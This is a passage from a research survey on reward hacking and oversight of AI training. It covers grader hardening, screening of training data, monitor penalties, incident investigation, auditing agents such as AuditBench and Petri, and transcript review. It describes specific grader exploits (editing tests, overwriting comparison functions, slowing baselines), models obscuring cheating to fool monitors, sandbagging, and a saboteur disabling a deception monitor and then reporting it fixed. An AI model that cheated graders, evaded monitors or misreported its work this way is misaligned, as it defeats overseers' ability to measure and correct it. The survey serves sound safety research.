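In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied whether learning to cheat on programming tests leads a model to misbehave in other ways. Rajan summarizes this line of work as showing that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalizes to broader misalignment. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda caution that earlier experiments of this kind had to prime the model to cheat, for instance through its prompt or extra training, which may affect how far the results apply to ordinary training.

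The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that a model repeatedly rewarded for exploiting imperfect graders may learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. The model could then apply this habit to tasks it has never seen.

According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 while it reviewed them. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic's researchers then trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, this model was more prone than Anthropic's production models to escape sandboxes, attack infrastructure and get around safety controls.

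Training concentrated on bad environments seems to be enough to cause serious misbehavior. The experiment doesn't show how much harm these environments do as a small part of a much larger training run. But waiting to test the finished model is risky. In its assessment of the models involved in its 2026 security incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

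Ordinary test scores may not reveal the problem either. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests changed the trained model's score on new problems by only 0.20 points. The experiment measured coding ability, which can stay the same while a model becomes more likely to cheat.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for this broader misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. If a supervisor can find the bad environments, removing them before training is safer than treating the model afterward.

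### Cheating a grader and repairing it

The direct way to test a grader is to try to get full marks without doing the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three models to do this. A *hacker* tries to cheat, a *fixer* changes the grader to block the cheat, and a *solver* does the task honestly to check that the new grader still accepts real solutions. The hacker then attacks the repaired grader.

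In a survey of 1,968 tasks from five collections, leading models that saw only the task description could cheat on 323 (16%), with 3,632 successful cheats in total. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same total, but across 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The difference probably comes from how the two papers count tasks that appear in more than one collection.

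In one of the tasks that Zeng and colleagues repaired, for example, the agent has to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, and the grader runs a set of tests on the result. At first the agent and the grader share a workspace, so the agent can edit the tests instead of fixing the bug.

The first repair moved the grading to a fresh sandbox and copied in only the agent's output. But that output was the whole project folder, including the tests, so edited tests could still replace the real ones. The fixer therefore allowed only the file the agent was supposed to change into the sandbox and added the grader's own tests.

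The submitted file still has to run during the tests, so code inside it can interfere with them. The hacker used such code to disable the standard function that compares the program's answers with the right ones. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function. The hacker's next file searched the running test program for that function and overwrote it too, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the test code. Later attacks made up answers for the known test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The fixer responded by checking correctness independently and requiring every test to finish.

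In the re-test, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the hacker and fixer, tried to cheat the grader with access to its code. It failed in all three attempts, but succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, using a batch of attacks collected in advance. That version still relied on the standard comparison function. Three attempts is very few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

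The results for all 102 Terminal Bench tasks are more informative. The hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Cheating without the grader's code | Cheating with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
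| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

A weaker model can therefore protect a grader from a stronger one to a useful degree, while interfering little with honest work. Its main advantage is being able to read the grader's code. When Zeng and colleagues removed the hacker's access to the code, Opus 5 with the code still cheated in 91.2% of attempts at the end.

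The last column is the worrying one because a model in training usually can't read its grader, but it makes an enormous number of attempts, and training reinforces any trick it stumbles on. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, where the task is to speed up a program that runs on a graphics chip. The grader divides the original program's running time by the new one's. A hacker that could read the grader's code slowed the original program down and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. No hacker found the trick in 49 attempts without the code. Almost any blind test before training would miss a trick that turns up once in ten thousand attempts, but the trick could still spread during training.

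### Repairs that don't repair anything

When a task comes with a known correct solution, developers can run that solution to check the supervisor's work. Rajan did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found errors at every stage.

The share of tasks found to be hackable depended heavily on which model was attacking. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8%. An environment that one supervisor has declared safe is therefore safe only from attackers about as capable as that supervisor. There were also false alarms, because the shortest way to pass the tests for a small bug is often to fix it. When Sonnet 5.5 hadn't seen the correct solution, 31% of the patches it submitted as successful cheats were the correct solution.

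Repairing the tasks went worse. Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block the cheats, but 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct solution. Adding such a test would make the task impossible to solve honestly. An AI judge then assessed whether each test blocked the cheat it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's "yes" verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. When the process didn't check the tests against the correct solution, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

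Fixing this takes little work. Each new test is run on the correct solution, which should pass, and on the cheat, which should fail. With both checks, Rajan's later work produced confirmed tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one public training set. The solver that Zhong and colleagues use helps when there is only one known solution, because it may solve the task in a different way. In their KernelBench work, they used only the known solution to save time, and at first nobody noticed that the fixer had blocked a legitimate way of loading code.

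Attacks also miss some kinds of loose grading. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values with blanks. Five graders gave full marks to clearly wrong outputs, and the one-shot attacks had not found a cheat on any of those five tasks. This method needs no language model, so a more capable model would have no way to deceive it.

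Tasks can also remain exploitable after humans repair them. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours fixing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Afterwards, Sonnet 5.5 could still cheat on 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled.

### Screening the data

For training data without a grader, a supervisor can look for signs of unwanted traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that uses a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the calculation. Someone describes a trait in words, such as sycophancy, and an automatic procedure has the model produce some answers that show the trait and others that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal states in the two groups:

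*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it),

where *h* is the model's internal state at some layer. To screen a training example, the supervisor feeds it through the model and measures how far the resulting state lies in the direction of *v*:

score = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|.

A high score suggests that training on the example would push the model toward the trait.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tests this on data that teaches a model false facts in two different ways. The researchers built vectors for eight traits, and each vector perfectly separated fresh examples of answers with the trait from answers without it. The results on the real training data were much less clear. Data that instructed the model to give false answers scored higher than the other kind for sycophancy on all seven facts, for dishonesty on four and for manipulativeness on three, but it scored lower for evil and callousness.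 Sycophancy was the only consistent signal, but the researchers consider it the hardest to interpret as a sign of misalignment and wouldn't expect to see it in data written in another style. The method also detects only traits that somebody has chosen in advance.

Reading the training data is not enough to tell what it will teach a model. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that another model produced and that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model can pick up a liking for some animal from lists of numbers in which a reviewer would find nothing suspicious.

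Screening training data works better when there is a reference to compare it with. Rajan ran 873 patches from one coding model's training data alongside the correct fixes, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the fix on a case that the bug report described. A model reviewed these differences and judged 60 patches (6.9% of the total) to be wrong, while a second model's review would raise the figure to as much as 10.5%. In a newer set from NVIDIA, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong. No person labeled any of these cases.

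### Reading transcripts during training

Some tricks appear only during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on 147 environments, whose developers checked for such tricks every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They searched for sessions in which the model read the grader's files or used the project's version history to reach later changes, which could contain the answer. They also searched for large groups of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning points. They reconstructed the work of the three best sessions in each environment to see what it actually did, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

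Ordinary code can do much of this search. A model that has to judge a transcript without that help may do very badly. In a small experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a model saw the task, the agent's transcript and the result, but not the grader's code or logs. It missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is less accurate than random guessing. The grader's code and logs matter because they show whether what the agent tried could affect the score.

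*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes other reasons why models miss reward hacks. The models relied too heavily on signs that the user was satisfied or that the agent was aware of what it was doing. They also tended to dismiss fake solutions as poor engineering. False alarms were rarer here, with the models unanimously flagging only 3.5% of the harmless transcripts. Requiring unanimity keeps that figure low, so it can't be compared directly with the 62.5%.

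Developers can reduce the number of runs a supervisor has to read by first running extra tests that the agent never saw. In *EvilGenie* (2025), no clear reward hack on an unambiguous problem passed all of these tests. But some agents cheated and still failed even the visible tests, so a supervisor that reads only successful runs will miss these cases.

A toy experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also suggests that a supervisor doesn't have to check everything. A small model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the grader checked only the last two, and a hint in the prompt gave a wrong answer that ended in the correct two digits. Ordinary training raised the model's reward while making its answers less correct. The model got 97.2% right when the researchers audited all the answers the grader had accepted and corrected the training accordingly, and 95.2% when they audited only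 a quarter of them. However, digits are much easier to check than an agent's transcript, and a reviewer with BenchShield's error rates would mostly add noise.

### Turning the verdict into a penalty

Punishing a model when a monitor finds it cheating can fail to stop the cheating and lead the model to obscure it in its reasoning. This is how Wong and colleagues summarize the result of Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which a weaker model read a stronger one's reasoning. Later work suggests that the same thing may happen even when the monitor sees only the model's outputs.

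Wong and colleagues looked more closely at how models escape a penalty. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems that it could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests, much as in the Astropy example. The monitors included a large language model that read the answers and a probe that read the model's internal states. Most training runs still ended in reward hacking when either monitor's output was used as a penalty.

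The model learned to make its cheating look legitimate. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with the language model as monitor. The share with printed lists of test results rose from 5% to 21%. Against the probe, the model first cheated in ways the probe already missed, and later changed its internal states so that the probe no longer flagged them.

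A monitor's accuracy before training predicted little of this. The researchers also simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were right 70% or 90% of the time. These did at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had started out more accurate, because random mistakes have no pattern that a model can learn. The researchers calculate that at 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25.

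These results support keeping some detectors out of training, but doing so gives less protection than one would hope. In the runs examined, after training against one language model monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. An excuse that misleads one language model apparently misleads most others too. A held-back detector should therefore work differently from the one used in training, for instance by running the code.

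Penalties can work in some cases. In a medical chat environment that rewarded agreement with the patient, combining a stronger judge, a stricter threshold and easier questions reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Developers can also leave flagged answers out of training instead of punishing them. When the probe flagged the answers, this completely prevented the change in internal states, although the model could still cheat in ways the probe didn't detect. Leaving out answers flagged by the language model didn't help.

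Using easier tasks also reduced reward hacking. On the hardest set of coding problems, where the model began with a 20% success rate, every unmonitored run ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where it began at 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs did. This fits the rule from the first section, since a model needs less monitoring when its honest work succeeds more often.

On this evidence, a monitor's findings are usually best used to fix the training environment. This removes the reward for cheating without rewarding the model for fooling the monitor, but loopholes that the monitor misses will remain.

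### Finding the cause after an incident

When a finished model does something alarming, developers need to know which part of its training caused it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, proposed a procedure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, companies would log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

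The investigators would first establish what happened and whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behavior, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff, see complete transcripts or environments, and have AI classifiers search the training data for similar incidents. A deeper investigation would include *ablations*, experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

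Investigations so far have had less evidence. METR's (2026) study of the Hugging Face attack relied mainly on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record the attack but not the training before it. Anthropic was also planning to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

The ablations matter because a classifier can only find a correlation. Suppose it finds that a misbehaving model tampered with its tests unusually often in one group of environments. Those environments may have taught the model to tamper. But the model may have already learned to tamper, and these environments may simply have given it the opportunity. Or the tasks may have been so hard that the model tried everything, including tampering, while it learned the habit somewhere else.

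Rajan's work contains a real case of this mistake. An AI attacker flagged 14 of the coding tasks as hackable, and 123 of 134 AI systems did better on those tasks than on others of similar difficulty, by 14.1 percentage points overall. Weak tests seemed to be inflating the scores, but three of the flags were wrong. Without them the gap shrank to 7.6 points, and randomly chosen tasks often showed a gap that large. A stronger attacker's flags gave a gap of 28.6 points, but mostly because an attacker can cheat only on tasks where it can pass the tests at all, and other systems tend to pass those tasks too.

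An ablation tests the cause directly, but it needs a fair comparison. Suppose the original model sabotages 12% of test tasks, and a copy retrained without the suspect environments sabotages 4%. The drop might be chance, because traits can shift during training for other reasons. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's preferences shifted even when its training data favoured none of them, and that the preferences that were initially strongest shifted most. The investigators should therefore also retrain several copies, leaving out the same number of randomly chosen environments each time. If those copies sabotage 11% to 13% of the tasks, removing the suspect environments probably caused the drop, but a range of 3% to 14% would show very little.

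An ablation can also miss an environment that teaches bad behaviour. If two groups of environments teach the same behaviour, the model can still learn it when either group is removed, so neither group seems to matter. Adding suspect environments, as Anthropic did with its 80, can show that they are able to cause the behaviour, but not that they caused it in the model under investigation. Retraining a leading model even once is expensive, so investigators will often have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, and then argue that the result applies to the original model.

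## Auditing a trained model with AI investigators

METR's procedure starts from an incident, but a developer about to release a model usually doesn't have one to investigate. An *audit* is an intensive examination of a finished model for hidden aims or unwanted behavior. Red-teaming usually starts with a known kind of harm and looks for inputs that cause it, whereas an auditor has to find out what is wrong, if anything is.

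### What an auditing agent does

An auditing agent gets a target model and tools for examining it. The basic tool is conversation. The agent can pose as a user and write the target's standing instructions. Some agents can also stage simulated situations, search the target's training data or read its internal states. The agent looks for something odd, forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it and writes a report. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an agent saw signs in the target's internal activity that the target recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did.

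Scoring the report is difficult because nobody knows for certain which flaws an ordinary model has. Researchers therefore run *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Repeating this with many models gives a detection rate.

That rate may not apply to aims that arise on their own. A planted flaw usually comes from a short burst of extra training on one subject, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the network. An aim that developed over long reinforcement learning might be spread more widely and be harder to find. It could also be easier to find, since researchers often train their test models to hide the flaw, and a model with a natural flaw may not try to hide it. The rate for planted flaws could therefore be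 higher or lower than the rate for natural ones, and it is most useful for comparing auditing methods.

### From human teams to agents

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early auditing game with human auditors in March 2025. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it.

It's hard to learn much more from games like this one. People who have heard the answer can't play again, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. The outcome also depends on what auditors can see. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which auditors with access only to inputs and outputs couldn't identify models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

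Researchers can have AI agents repeat the same game from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's investigator agent found the objective from the Marks game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

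That is a large gain, but smaller than independent runs should give. The first section's formula gives a 43% chance of finding the objective with four independent runs at 13% each, and a 75% chance with ten. Either the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining step sometimes discarded a correct finding. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so both measured success rates may be too high.

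Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behavior a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the planted behavior from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to go through the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic used this agent in its audit of Claude Opus 4 and described some of its findings in the model's *system card*, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing.

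### AuditBench's 56 altered models

A tool can do well in a single auditing game just because it suits that game's model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted each of 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in four different ways. One version of the model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally.

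Half of the 56 models learned their behavior from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior. At first, many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method trained a model on examples of evasive replies, and the stricter one also penalized confessions.

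The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then named ten behaviors the model might have. A run counted as a success if a second model judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
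| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In *text completion*, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In *prefilling*, the investigator writes the beginning of the target's reply and the target continues from there. The investigator can also have the target write the user's next message, which may reveal what its training conversations were like. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training, although it rarely found it through conversation alone.

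These tools helped only when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and ran them all. Without the second model, the investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

The five tools that read or change the target's internal states did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models given the stricter training. Steering toward honesty, which shifts the target's internal states in the direction associated with honest answers, made results worse in every setting. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

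This seems to conflict with the Marks game, where Anthropic found that internal-state tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. How the target models were trained may explain part of the difference. Internal-state tools helped on the AuditBench models that were trained on documents, and Marks and colleagues had also trained their model on documents.

Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer either. For a model that cheats by writing test answers into its code, one tool pointed to internal features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the transcripts plainly showed a model becoming more and more excited as conversations continued, but the investigator called this sycophancy. A more capable investigator might reach the right answer from such evidence more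 often.

The target's training mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stricter training. On the latter, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is the least encouraging result in the benchmark, because these models most resemble one that conceals its aims from its supervisor.

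### Petri, from instruction to score

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the auditing tool used in several experiments above. An audit begins with a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario written by a researcher. In one scenario, a hospital administrator asks the target, the AI system being audited, to review a difficult patient's case. The patient's files include a memo saying that administrators monitor treatment recommendations and will shut down systems that favor expensive ones. The target also has access to a settings file that can turn off the monitoring.

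The auditor, a language model, turns this into a situation. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the administrator, and invents the tools and their outputs, so no real hospital computer or settings file is needed. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. Early auditors seldom did this and instead repeated the request or applied more pressure, which usually led to more refusals.

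A judge model then reads the transcript. It quotes the important passages before it writes a summary, which made it less likely to invent details. It then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as user deception and self-preservation. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The first release came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. One finding was that some models given broad powers inside a simulated company tried to report it to outsiders for wrongdoing, sometimes even when it was only dumping clean water into the ocean, which was harmless according to the files. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly playing along with a story. It also warns that average scores are useful only for comparing models, because they depend on the choice of scenarios.

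Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) focuses on making tests harder for the target model to recognize. A second model checks each of the auditor's moves before the target receives it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the old seed instructions and added 70 new ones. On Claude models, the rewritten seed instructions and the checks together reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. But the opportunities to misbehave also became less conspicuous, and some targets missed them. This probably explains at least part of why several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative.

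In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the third version, released at the same time. This version lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately and includes Dish, the add-on for testing agents inside real software.

### How far to trust the scores

The checks Anthropic published with Petri compare judges' scores with their own repeat scores and with other judges' scores, but not with human scores. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the rank correlation was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order both times. Different judges agreed less, and some may favor models from their own developer.

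*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares three AI judges with a human annotator, though these judges assess narrow behaviors, unlike Petri's general judge. The annotator labeled ten transcripts for each judge without seeing its verdicts. One judge agreed with the annotator on 7 of the 10. The researchers attribute the disagreements to the annotator misreading the scoring rules. They may be right, but then the annotator's labels weren't a reliable standard either. Even if the ten transcripts had been chosen at random, 7 matches would be compatible with true agreement of anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and the researchers deliberately included borderline cases.

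Judges agree even less about how realistic a test is. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three models rated the same transcripts on Petri's realism score. Their agreement was 0.14 for tests of harmful compliance, 0.15 for reward hacking and −0.04 for sycophancy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement this low can arise partly because the transcripts hardly differ in realism, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which test is more realistic.

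Comparing a test transcript with a real one measures realism better. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real standing instructions, tool definitions and code. In tests of reward hacking, the share of comparisons in which the audit looked more realistic than the real transcript rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The amount of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is some reassurance that the less realistic tests measured it accurately.

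The auditor's writing style can also reveal that a conversation is a test. Anthropic found that its simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

### From audits to release decisions

Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Developers also use other evidence besides Petri's scores. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model that inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and called this tidying up. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a tool that translates internal states into words labeled the step a "cleanup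 to avoid detection", whereas a judge with only the transcript might have accepted the model's explanation.

A better audit result doesn't by itself mean a safer release. The same system card describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model but also as the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

In a risk report, Anthropic has also cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the audits can support that claim. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work but not to hide it. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one version edited the monitor to stop looking for signs of deception,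 then reported that the problem was fixed.

The researchers ran Petri on these three models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts with the settings they would use before a release. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

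The automated report identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report left it out. Their average scores were also no higher than those of the harmless models. All five models misbehaved erratically, which made the serious cases hard to pick out. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts himself. If the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three.

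For a developer, this means audit reports should include the worst transcripts, not just averages. Practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted to know what an audit had covered, how it had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix.

### Transluce's plan for a specialist auditor

All of these auditors are general-purpose models that start with no specific knowledge of the target. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organization Transluce to train a model to answer questions about one target, such as whether it has an objective that it wouldn't disclose.

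The assistant would first learn from the results of many varied experiments on the target. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers would then teach it to reason about harder questions, and a final stage would teach it to turn plain-language questions into tests.

Each test is a short computer program. To look for sandbagging, for example, a program takes a description of a kind of task and has a language model write 20 tasks that fit it. It gives the target each task twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A judge rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average is more than 1.5 points higher without the label. After training on many such results, the assistant should be able to work backward from a gap of more than 1.5 points to the kinds of task likely to produce it. People could then check its suggestions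 by running the program on them.

Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because running the program gives the true output. That is correct, but the output may not answer the question someone meant to ask. A target might ignore a crude label but still recognize a subtler test, or the judge might rate skill inaccurately.

Another problem is that gaps can arise by chance. If ratings for replies to the same task have a standard deviation of 2, a target that never sandbags would still show a gap of more than 1.5 about 0.9% of the time. A search through 10,000 kinds of task would therefore turn up about 90 false cases, but rerunning the program on fresh tasks would eliminate nearly all of them.

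The assistant was still a proposal in July 2026. Steinhardt shows how to write some oversight questions as programs, but his claim that every well-defined question can be written this way is a hypothesis. No one has yet shown that a model trained this way would find hidden aims better than a general-purpose agent. The nearest existing tool is the *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's internal states in words. In AuditBench, it helped with 8 of the 14 behaviors when the models had been trained on documents and had received the milder training.

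### What a clean audit is worth

Let *π* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden aim. Let *d* be the audit's detection rate and *f* its false-positive rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

*π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that audits raise no false alarms. At the average success rate on AuditBench's easiest kind of model, a clean audit would lower that estimate to about 5%. At the rate on the hardest kind, the estimate would fall only to 8%.

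Even these numbers are rough, because AuditBench's investigator always names ten behaviors, and somebody would have to work out which of them, if any, were real. The benchmark also doesn't give a false-positive rate, because all 56 models had a planted behavior.

Repeating the audit helps with some flaws much more than others, which an average detection rate doesn't show. Using conversation alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so ten runs would almost never miss it. In one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation, it found the skepticism in only 1 of 16 runs, so ten runs would still miss it about half the time.

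Small trials also leave the detection rate uncertain. Bowman caught all three saboteurs, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as low as 37%. An auditor would have to catch 59 in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95%.

Still, Treutlein and colleagues have reasonable evidence that if a person has read the worst transcripts and found no sabotage, the model probably isn't openly sabotaging its developer in the kinds of work the audit simulated. Their evidence doesn't cover a model that recognizes the audit and behaves well during it, or one whose sabotage looks like ordinary mistakes. Nobody has measured *d* for either kind of model, so a cautious developer should change its estimate very little.

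## Reading agents' records and estimating overall risk

An audit mostly shows how a model behaves in invented situations. Once agents are doing real work, a supervisor can read the transcripts of that work for signs of trouble. Karnofsky hoped that AI systems could also keep a running estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

### From a transcript to a verdict

A long-running agent can leave a transcript of several million tokens, more than a model can reliably take in at once. The supervisor therefore splits it into pieces and scores each one against a written rule, such as "flag any attempt to change the grader's files". Because a piece may make little sense without what came before, the supervisor can keep a running summary and read it alongside the next piece. Another rule then turns the scores into a verdict on the whole transcript, for example by taking the highest score, and people review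 the doubtful cases.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a process of this kind, which METR used to study the attack on Hugging Face. A model went through about 1,300 transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people. It picked out the most relevant entries in each piece, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5. A second agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, checked some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers then read selected passages themselves. The random sample helps because the first model may underrate something important, and anyone who read only the highest-rated entries would miss it.

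Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released free tools for the same job. One, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

A supervisor that summarizes an agent's record piece by piece can lose evidence at every step. An agent might copy a password in the third piece and use it in the fortieth, and each piece could look harmless by itself. The supervisor would connect them only if it had thought the password worth mentioning in its summary before it knew what the agent would do with it.

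Splitting a transcript into pieces also increases false alarms. If each transcript has 50 pieces and the supervisor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces, with independent errors, about 22% of harmless transcripts will contain at least one flag. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per piece. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it applies to pieces or to whole transcripts.

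### How much misbehavior the readers catch

In October 2025 METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a test for transcript readers. It contains transcripts of leading models working on METR's benchmark tasks. People labeled some of these for misbehavior, and METR tested whether AI systems found the same cases.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test a year later. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

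Every model caught one easy case, in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. o3 found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It also wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now mark every submission as correct.

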